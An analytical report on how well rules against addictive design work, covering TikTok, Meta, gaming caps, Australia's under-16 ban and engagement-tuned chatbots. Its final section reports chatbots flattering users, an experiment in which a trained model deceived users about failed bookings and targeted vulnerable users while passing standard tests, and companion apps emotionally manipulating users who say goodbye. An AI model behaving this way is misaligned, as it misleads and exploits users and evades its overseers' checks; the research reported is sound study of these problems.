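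The Commission's investigators studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, since the alleged harm came from repetition. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and obtained internal documents and data. They concluded that dispersion didn't work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. One official said the investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm, which is encouraging for regulators, who can't inspect a recommender system just by opening the app. The Commission kept its testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't design around them.

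TikTok told the news service MLex that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gave users direct control over what they saw. Dittmer (2026) wrote in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* on 16 November that TikTok had yet to respond formally. Dittmer thinks the Act's great weakness is that regulators have to prove a breach without first setting clear standards, and wants companies to prove that their designs are safe.

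The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what people say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch. This would change the product more than any reminder could, but TikTok would still have to choose among the many videos that match a stated interest. If a girl says she likes football, the software could pick the football clips most likely to keep her watching and still maximise her time on the app.

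The proposed KIDS Act raises a similar problem. Martin reports that it would stop platforms relying *solely* on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Suppose a platform gives each video a score of

0.99*W* + 0.01*S*,

where *W* is predicted watch time and *S* is how well the video matches the child's stated interests, both out of 10. A gripping video that has nothing to do with her interests (*W* = 10, *S* = 0) scores 9.9. A perfect match that she would watch for half as long (*W* = 5, *S* = 10) scores about 5.1. The platform isn't relying solely on engagement, but the gripping video still wins easily. Regulators would have to test which videos children actually receive, as the Commission did with TikTok.

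### TikTok Lite's rewards

TikTok has withdrawn a design in Europe before. In spring 2024, it launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a programme that gave adults points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. In April, the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme because TikTok hadn't assessed the risks first. TikTok suspended it within days. In August, it made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme that would get around the withdrawal.

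The case took less than four months, partly because TikTok had little to lose. The rewards were new, available in only two EU countries and separate from the main app, so removing them did not affect the rest of its business. TikTok also faced losing the product immediately, as Betfred did with its cycling game, rather than a fine several years later.

The commitment stopped TikTok from paying people to watch, but it didn't cover other designs that keep them watching. The February 2026 findings concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, all of which remained in TikTok's main app. The commitment also didn't bind other companies. In February 2026, the Commission opened a case against the online shop Shein, partly over the points it gives users for activity.

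### Facebook's habit of resetting the feed

The Act also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling, meaning recommendations based on data about the user. In 2025, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom tested how they did this. Mohanlal reports in *Investigation* that Facebook, Snapchat and TikTok formally complied but made the option hard to find. TikTok users had to press and hold a video, while Facebook and Snapchat users had to go to a separate page.

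After a user chose the non-profiled feed, TikTok and Snapchat kept that setting. Facebook went back to the profiled feed whenever someone closed and reopened the app, so users had to choose again each time. Facebook complied only nominally, because it offered the choice that the law required but made it tiresome to keep.

In October 2025, in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep the feed they had chosen, even after restarting the app. Meta said it would appeal. The order is narrow, but a user can easily check compliance by choosing the feed without profiling, closing the app, and seeing what appears when it reopens.

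The judgment would probably have little effect on total use, because the profiled feed would remain the default. If one Dutch user in twenty switched to the other feed and used Facebook 20% less, like the people given chronological feeds in the 2020 experiment, average use would fall by 1%, slightly less than the drop TikTok's prompt produced among teenagers. But those who switched might benefit a good deal. The judgment also left the choice to each user, which makes it easier to defend than a ban on personalised feeds.

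### How Meta's American settlement changed the defaults

Meta's settlement with American states in August 2026 changed more of the default settings for teenagers. When Béjar and his colleagues tested Instagram in 2025, teenagers who wanted to hide like counts had to do so on each post after publishing it. The settlement requires Meta to hide them by default, and teenagers no longer have to go through 50 switches to avoid notifications at school. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media called the agreement imperfect but welcomed its "safety-by-default rules" (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

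The two-hour daily limit is less strict than it sounds, since the average teenager spent only 108.5 minutes a day on TikTok before TikTok added its prompt. If teenagers spend about as long on Instagram and Facebook together, the limit will mainly affect the heaviest users, who are probably the ones it should affect. The block after midnight will probably affect more teenagers. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law told Bansal and Hendrix that the agreement relied too much on parental controls and too little on changing the default algorithms.

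TikTok's settlement with Alabama uses some of the same language, but Keller calls its product commitments "pretty weak compared to Meta's". European officials told reporters that the agreement did not address the recommender system as deeply as their own case.

### What would show a real change

Meta says that teenagers with Teen Accounts spend less time on Instagram at night. If so, it could publish the figures, which would need to show use before and after each design change. Ideally, they would also cover a similar group that didn't get the change, because teenagers also spend less time online when the summer holidays end. The figures would need to include minors who registered as adults, as far as Meta could identify them. Otherwise, a teenager who avoided the limits by lying about her age would look like one who had stopped using the app.

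The Commission has already named two of the most useful measures, minors' use at night and how often people open the app. Averages can hide what happens to the heaviest users, so companies could also report how many teenagers were still scrolling at 2 a.m. on a school night, and ask a random sample of them whether they had wanted to keep scrolling.

Companies know how to make these comparisons. TikTok compared teenagers with and without its prompt. Martin also describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had excluded about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of those users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A regulator shouldn't ask a company to withhold a protection it believes in. But a company could introduce a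 change in one country a few months before another, as companies often do with new features, or compare two versions that both seem likely to help.

People outside the company also need to see the results. Under its settlement, Meta must plan how to correct any serious weakness the independent auditor finds. But the auditor's recommendations aren't binding, and Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Parents and other regulators may therefore never learn whether the limits worked. Publishing totals for each age group and hour of the day would reveal nothing about any individual teenager and little that would help a competitor.

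The figures should also cover at least a year after each change, so that they would show the effect of any offsetting redesign.

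## Whether users move elsewhere when limits are imposed

A usage limit can fail even if the company doesn't change its product, because users respond to limits too. A girl who reaches a one-hour limit on a video app might keep watching on her mother's account (evasion), open a game instead (displacement), or put down her phone, as lawmakers hope. Most limits probably lead to some of each, and researchers can easily mistake one for another.

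Suppose she used to watch for two hours a day. Under the limit, she watches for an hour using her own account and 20 minutes using her mother's, plays a game for 25 minutes, and spends the remaining 15 away from screens. The limit seems to cut her use by 60 minutes if researchers measure only her account, 40 if they measure all her viewing, and 15 if they measure her total screen time.

| Measure | Fall in minutes a day |
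|---|---|
| Time on her own account | 60 |
| Time on the app, on any account | 40 |
| Time on all screens | 15 |

A company that counts only its registered minors would accurately report the fall of 60 minutes, but her parents would probably care more about the 15 minutes.

### China's caps on video games

China's caps on minors' gaming are among the strictest in the world. From November 2019, under-18s could play online games for up to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on holidays. In August 2021, the government cut this to only 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Players have to register with an official ID, and the game logs minors out when their time is up.

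Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, used records of more than seven billion hours of play to test whether the 2019 cap made heavy play rarer. They found that heavy play on an account was 1.14 times more likely in any given week after the cap. They didn't treat this as a meaningful increase because they had decided in advance that only a ratio of 2 would matter in practice. The result held when they also analysed the 2021 rule.

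Two studies of the 2021 rule found that it worked much better. In *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,715 children with an average age of just under 11 and reported that 93.6% complied and that average gaming time fell by more than a quarter.

Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* used a national survey of high-school students aged 16 to 19. The restrictions applied only to those under 18, so Wang compared how the habits of minors and older students changed between earlier surveys and 2022. Minors cut their internet use by 56 minutes a day relative to the older students.

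| Study | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zendle and colleagues | Game records, players' ages unknown | No fall in heavy play |
| Zhou and colleagues | Children's own reports | Gaming fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day |
| Wang | Survey comparing minors with young adults | Internet use fell by 56 minutes a day |

The 2019 cap was much looser than the 2021 rule. According to figures Wang cites, 24% of minors who used the internet played mobile games for more than 90 minutes on weekdays in 2019, so most could obey the cap without changing anything. The 2021 rule banned play from Monday to Thursday.

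That can't be the whole explanation, because Zendle and colleagues found no fall in heavy play after the 2021 rule either. But they didn't know which players were minors. Suppose minors made up a fifth of heavy players. Even if all of them had stopped, heavy play would have fallen by only 20%, and growth among adults could have hidden that.

Their data also came from only one part of the industry. Zendle and Drachen's (2023) white paper on the study, *No Evidence of Reduction in Heavy Gaming Following Chinese Playtime Mandates*, names the source as Unity Technologies, which makes software for building games. They suggest that compliance may have been uneven because the industry has so many small and medium-sized developers. Minors mostly play big multiplayer games such as Honor of Kings, and the publishers of those games had more to lose by ignoring the government.

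The surveys probably make the 2021 rule look more effective than it was, because children may not admit to breaking it. Zhou and colleagues found 44 minutes of play a day after the rule, or about five hours a week, while the rule allows about three. They note that some of this could be offline play, which the rule doesn't cover. Some of it was probably evasion. Wang cites reports from parents and students that about a third of minors used their parents' accounts. Wang also cites industry figures in which the share of minors who played less than three hours a week, or not at all, rose only from 68% to 75%. The rule therefore probably reduced minors' gaming, but by less than a compliance rate of 93.6% suggests.

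### Where the gaming time went

Wang's study also provides some evidence against displacement. Students' total internet use fell by almost an hour, whereas it would have stayed about the same if they had spent their lost gaming time on videos and social media. The fall is more than three times the fall in gaming that Zhou and colleagues found, possibly because Wang's students were older and because teenagers who can't play with their friends may also chat less online about the game. Each survey had fewer than 1,000 students, so the true figure could be quite different. Wang also cites a study of rural teenagers that found much less smartphone gaming after the rule and no shift to offline games or other leisure activities.

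The time saved didn't measurably improve students' study habits, grades or health, and students reported slightly lower wellbeing. Better grades would have been hard to detect in the survey, though, because students reported their class rank on a five-point scale, and they can't all move up in rank even if the whole class improves.

For a better measure, Wang used results from a practice exam that 19,203 final-year students in the city of Binzhou took five months after the rule began. Some had been 18 for months and could play as much as they liked, while others were still minors. In academic schools in areas with good internet access, students who had been free of the rule for longer scored slightly lower. This suggests that the rule helped some students a little, although Wang found no robust effect overall. Limiting games probably won't lead children to do homework instead.

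Chinese teenagers who can't play a game can still open a short-video app. Douyin and Kwai, two of the largest, offer a Youth Mode for minors. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) collected more than 8,500 videos in this mode and found none that were potentially harmful. But in its survey of 683 teenagers, only 41.5% of 12- and 13-year-olds and 30.6% of 16- and 17-year-olds used Youth Mode, and the rest could avoid its restrictions without a parent's account.

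### South Korea's midnight curfew

From November 2011 until the end of 2021, South Korea's "shutdown law" barred under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m., but didn't limit how long they could play at other times. The government wanted them to sleep, but studies of the law have generally found little or no gain in average sleep.

Average sleep would have been hard to change even if the law had worked well. Suppose 5% of children used to play past midnight, and the law got each of them to sleep 40 minutes longer. The average would rise by only two minutes, which a survey could easily miss, although the extra 40 minutes would matter a lot to those children.

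The law also had large gaps. A child could play on a parent's account, and the curfew largely left out mobile games just as smartphones were becoming common. Ireland's proposed night-time closure under the KIDS Act has a similar gap because it leaves out games.

### Australia's under-16 ban

Australia set a minimum age for accounts rather than a time limit. Since 10 December 2025, social media companies have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The regulator, eSafety, listed ten platforms it thought the law covered, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty, and children may still watch whatever a platform shows to people who haven't logged in.

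Companies removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. These totals make the ban look more effective than it was, because one child can have several accounts and may have stopped using some of them long ago.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, just before the ban and about three months after it began. The share with an account on at least one of the ten platforms fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one in the past four weeks fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, and children reported using social media as often as before.

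Out of every 100 children, 13 had an account before the ban but no longer had one three months after it. Ten of those 13 still used at least one of the platforms, either without logging in or through someone else's account, and three had stopped. The ban may still have made the platforms less habit-forming for some of the ten. A child who watches YouTube without logging in doesn't get notifications about new videos, and YouTube has less information about what will keep them watching.

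Most of the children who kept accounts didn't need a sophisticated workaround. When eSafety asked why they still had an account, half said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. The account listed their age as 16 or over for 37%, and 18% said the platform's age check had got their age wrong. About 11% had help from a parent, and only 7% had used a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

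Children therefore keep using the platforms more because of the companies' weak enforcement than because of their own ingenuity. eSafety has identified serious compliance failures at five major platforms, Digital Watch reports. In June, the government proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million and letting eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*).

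If companies check ages properly, more children will probably try to get around the checks. When Britain required age checks for pornography, visits to pornographic sites fell by 30% to 50%, but subscriptions to some VPN services rose more than tenfold. The fall in visits is encouraging for Australia, though some of it may reflect people who used a VPN and so no longer counted as British visitors. Teenagers may also try harder to stay in touch with their friends than adults would to visit a particular website.

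### What the BMJ study can show

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 16. Three months into the ban, more than 85% of those under 16 still used the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Depending on their age group, 15% to 19% had used a fake account and 9% to 29% someone else's. Only 2% or 3% had used a VPN or a similar tool.

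Barnes and colleagues estimated the ban's effect by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be alike apart from the ban, so a sudden difference in social media use at 16 would probably be due to the ban. They found no clear difference. The estimated gap in daily use was about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval stretched more than 80 points in either direction. The estimate relied on only 87 teenagers close to the age limit, so it is compatible with a very large effect or none.

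The comparison may also understate the ban's effect. A girl who had turned 16 a month before the follow-up was still 15 when the ban began, so she may have lost her account too. If so, the ban would have affected both groups, making the difference between them smaller.

A simpler comparison gives some evidence that the ban reduced daily use. The share of 14- and 15-year-olds who used social media every day fell from 78% to 69%, while among those who were 16 or older at the follow-up it rose from 80% to 89%. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the same trend, the ban reduced their daily use by about 17 points. But the older teenagers may have increased their use for reasons that didn't apply to the younger group, such as having just become old enough for an account. Among 12- and 13-year-olds, daily use barely changed.

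For now, the best reading of the study by Barnes and colleagues is that the ban clearly didn't keep most under-16s off social media but may have reduced use somewhat among 14- and 15-year-olds. They planned another survey for December 2026.

### Later results and a more optimistic figure

A smaller survey suggests that enforcement was still weak in July 2026. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15. Although 57 had lost an account, 105 had kept or created at least one. Fewer than half had been asked to verify their age. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024, but any differences between the two groups could have hidden a modest effect.

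eSafety had given a more favourable figure in June, when it said the share of under-16s with accounts had fallen from 49.7% to 31.3%, according to The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026). That figure probably comes from eSafety's survey of parents of children aged 8 to 15, taken about six weeks after the ban began and reported in *Under the new age restrictions*.

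Parents may not be the best source on whether their children use social media. In the later study of 803 children, the share of social media users whose parents didn't know they used it rose from 23% to 33%. If a ban leads children to hide their use, a survey of parents will make it look more successful than it is. Such a ban may also make children less willing to tell their parents when they run into trouble online.

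The ban may have begun to change what children think is normal. The share who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. This could matter later, because a child loses less by leaving an app when her friends aren't on it. But the children's own habits had barely changed, so some may have been repeating what they had heard about the ban.

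### Whether Australian children switched apps

Meta has argued that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. In Australia, few had moved completely three months after the ban. The share of children in eSafety's study who used only social media platforms outside the ten on its list rose from 0.3% before the ban to 2.1% afterwards. This is an increase of about 14 children, and some of it may be because the follow-up survey asked about more apps.

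Adding an app was more common than switching. The share who used Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share who used BeReal, a photo-sharing app, rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. Reddit use rose from 6.1% to 9.4%, even though eSafety considers Reddit covered by the ban. eSafety acknowledges that apps gain and lose popularity anyway, so these changes may not be due to the ban.

The share of children who used messaging services at least once a day rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, while the share who played online games every day rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. The ban is unlikely to explain all the growth in messaging. More children started messaging daily than lost their social media accounts, and the growth was clear only among girls, who were using social media as often as before. The children were also a few months older and had started a new school year, which gives children more people to message.

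Barnes and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked teenagers how their habits had changed since the ban. Depending on age group, 20% to 54% said they spent more time on messaging apps, and only 3% to 13% said less. But these ranges include teenagers who were 16 or older and could legally keep their accounts. More teenagers reported an increase in outdoor play than a decrease, but the period included Australia's summer holidays.

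Even if the ban did cause the growth in messaging, most parents would probably prefer it to the feed. A conversation with friends has natural pauses, and no recommender system chooses what comes next. A move from Snapchat to another app with an endless feed would be much worse.

Neither study found that children were turning to AI chatbots instead. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used chatbots, assistants or companions. In Barnes and colleagues' study, 23% to 40% said they spent less time with AI companions, and 8% to 12% said they spent more. This is weak evidence about what would happen under a stricter ban, because most of these children still had social media and so had little extra time to fill.

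### What people do when they can't get around a block

Aridor (2022), in *The Social Network Mixtape*, tested a block much harder to evade. He used parental control software to shut off participants' access to Instagram or YouTube and monitored how they spent their time on digital services. Participants spent a substantial part of the freed time away from digital devices. They also switched to other apps, including some in categories that competition authorities don't usually treat as rivals of the blocked app.

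This is some of the best evidence that limits can reduce screen time, because it doesn't rely on people's memories or on a single company's records. It suggests that if people couldn't use Instagram, they would spend some of that time away from screens instead of moving all of it to other apps.

Because of what people did after the block ended, Aridor built a model with inertia, in which people tend to keep using the same apps. This fits Allcott and colleagues' finding that use stayed lower after the payments to cut it ended. Displacement could also last if someone gets used to a new app while the old one is blocked.

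A national rule, unlike the experiment, also affects a person's friends. If only one girl loses Instagram, her friends stay on it, so she can't follow them to another app. A whole class that loses it can move to another app together, which would increase displacement. But the classmates would also all have more free time, making it easier to arrange something offline, such as a game of football. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

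It also gave rival companies no reason to respond, unlike India's ban on TikTok. In June 2020, the government blocked TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps on security grounds. TikTok had about 200 million users in India, and its rivals moved quickly to win them. Instagram launched Reels, its short-video feature, there the following month, and YouTube began testing Shorts in September. Indian companies launched similar apps too. People lost their TikTok accounts and followers, but they could soon watch the same kind of endless feed elsewhere.

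India wasn't trying to reduce screen time, so this doesn't mean its ban failed. But a government that blocked one addictive app to protect teenagers could expect the same response from other companies. Limits that apply to a whole type of product give rivals less to gain. Australia's law covers any service that meets its definition of social media, and since November 2025 more services have told eSafety they think it applies to them. A new copy of TikTok that met the definition would also have to keep under-16s from having accounts, although a small company might be even slower to check users' ages than the large ones have been.

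## How chatbots become tuned for engagement and why feature lists may miss it

A chatbot can keep people talking without a feed, autoplay or streaks. It holds their attention mainly through the content and tone of its replies, which come from a trained model that an inspector can't read like a settings menu. Engagement tuning means training or adjusting the model so that people use it longer or come back more often. A company can do this on purpose or unintentionally, by rewarding replies that people like and keeping the model versions they return to.

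### From a thumbs-up to flattery

A large language model, the software behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the developer's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score usually combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

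Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 8 out of 10 for correctness and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total and correctness for the rest, the honest reply wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If approval counts for half, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6. The flattering reply wins whenever approval counts for more than 37.5%, even if nobody at the company wants flattery.

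Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise users regardless of the facts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the model's high-scoring replies. For example, if 20% of all the model's replies flatter the user but 40% of its high-scoring replies do, training it towards the high-scoring replies will make it flatter users more often.

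A company can also make a chatbot more engaging by choosing between finished versions. Suppose it makes five versions, and the share of users who return each day varies among them by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best of the five will be about 1.2 points above average. Five updates chosen this way would add nearly 6 points if the gains lasted, even though the company never trained any version to bring people back.

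### The GPT-4o update

Both routes seem to have mattered in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

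OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT on Friday 25 April. The chatbot, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

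Before launch, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that OpenAI tested several candidate versions on users, and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it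 anyway. In its own account, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but didn't mention that users were more likely to return to HH.

Dropping the thumbs-up signal would therefore have solved only part of the problem. More A/B tests of the same kind wouldn't have caught the flattery, because a version that flattered people into returning would have looked like an improvement.

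OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testers and planning optional early trials. It also promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results looked good. These steps changed how it checked models but not its commercial reasons for wanting people to return. The version it restored dated from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones.

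In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less, and some found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI then scheduled GPT-4o to be retired altogether on 13 February 2026. It said 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which would be about 800,000 people based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025. Many protested, partly because the newer model seemed much colder. Their protests could mean that GPT-4o gave them something valuable, that they had become dependent on it, or, probably, some of both.

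The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Cases collected by reporters can't show how often such crises happen or what would have happened without the chatbot. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users, which at ChatGPT's size amounts to 1.2 million people.

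### Experiments on training

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that training on users' ratings could make a model harmful and deceptive. The researchers rewarded a small model that already had safety training with ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged the drug use and confirmed bookings that didn't exist.

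The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement, and gave those users backgrounds that hinted they were gullible or dependent. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training. A regulator who tested it with typical users would also have missed the harmful behavior.

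Williams and colleagues also tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model began talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is close to an offsetting redesign, except that nobody designed it. The model was still rewarded for avoiding bad news, so when the filter blocked one way of doing that, training produced another.

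The simulated users were cruder than real people, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. But the GPT-4o update soon showed that real users' ratings can also push a model towards flattery. Nobody has shown, though, that the updated model singled out vulnerable people in this way.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) complicates this explanation. The study covered three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Copies trained on example answers, but not yet on preferences, were already about as sycophantic on average as the finished models. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose more, from 82% to 94%, in a later stage that rewards answers software can verify.

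A law against training on thumbs-up ratings would therefore leave much of the sycophancy in place, just as a ban on one feature leaves the others. The study doesn't show that OpenAI misdiagnosed its update, though, because the models were research models, and no company was choosing among them by how many users returned the next day.

Inspecting the training data may not reveal that a chatbot has been tuned for engagement, either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a model can become sycophantic by learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers that look harmless individually, if a more sycophantic model wrote the preferred ones. An inspector could read hundreds of these pairs without noticing a problem.

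### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Makers of companion chatbots have the most to gain from keeping a conversation going, and saying goodbye is a good way to test whether their chatbots prolong it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper, tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies to the goodbye.

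PolyBuzz answered with emotional manipulation 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average of the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then randomly gave each person one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

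| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

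Clingy and coercive replies put people off, which gives companies some reason to avoid them. But the hint held people longest and made them no more likely to want to quit, so companies risk little by using it. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages that followed the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

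The effect on total use may still be small. In three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in only 12% to 23%. If users say goodbye in 20% of conversations, chatbots reply manipulatively to 37% of those goodbyes, and each manipulative reply adds as much time as the hint did, the average gain is about 6 seconds per conversation. But longer conversations contain more goodbyes, so heavy users would get these replies more often. The experiments also lasted only one session, so they don't show what happens when a companion someone is attached to replies this way every night.

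De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the replies came from training, from the apps' instructions to their models or from deliberate design. A company could quickly delete a scripted line, but behavior learned in training might return with the next update.

The same pull can operate throughout a conversation. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that ended every turn with another question, even after a natural stopping point. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. This is only a correlation, and people who are falling for a chatbot would probably talk to it for longer anyway. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed the same people twice, links sustained companionship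 with less contact with other people and, through that, with lower wellbeing. It also found that heavy users tended to remain so.

### What a feature list can't name

A blacklist could cover some of these designs. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a pop-up on Character.AI that plays on guilt when it asks people deleting their accounts whether they are sure. An inspector could find that within minutes. The study also found that constant agreement sustained people's dependence, but a blacklist can't ban agreement, because users are sometimes right. Follow-up questions are just as hard to ban, because asking how long a pain has lasted may be the most useful part of a medical conversation.

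A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour without changing any feature an inspector would see. In late 2025, Building Humane Technology tested 15 models in 800 situations, such as a teenager worrying about her body. Rumage (2025) reports that most models behaved safely by default, but according to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*, two-thirds behaved harmfully after simple instructions to disregard people's wellbeing. A companion app using another company's model could add such an instruction to the system prompt in a minute. Users may notice a change before any regulator does. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companions, describes a model update that altered a companion's recognisable personality while the account and conversation history stayed the same.

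Suppose a law bans guilt-tripping farewells, and a company removes them in good faith. If the company keeps choosing versions by how many people return each day, the next version might flatter users a little more mid-conversation. Regulators face the same difficulty with recommender systems, but a chatbot can vary in more ways than the order of a list of videos can.

### Testing the behaviour instead

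Regulators have a large advantage with chatbots because anyone can talk to them. A tester can send the same thousands of messages to the old and new versions and compare the replies. Sending 200 farewell messages to each version would give her about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in manipulative replies from 10% to 20%. With 2,000 per version, she could reliably detect a rise from 10% to 13%. By contrast, measuring a feature's effect on wellbeing could take tens of thousands of people.

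*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a large-scale example of such testing. It has 809 metrics, each describing one helpful or harmful behaviour. For each metric, a language model writes three situations and adapts each one for a teenager and an adult, making six scenarios. Another model plays the user for six turns, with a hidden goal of drawing out the bad behaviour, and a third judges the transcript. Running every scenario on ten models produced 48,540 conversations.

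MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that the ten models tested avoided harmful behaviours in 53.1% of the relevant tests. In emotional conversations, they avoided prompting users to keep engaging in only 1.7%. Each metric covers 60 conversations across the ten models, so if that figure comes from a single metric, it represents one conversation. The models also gave support free of cues that encourage dependence less often to simulated teenagers than to adults, by 20 points.

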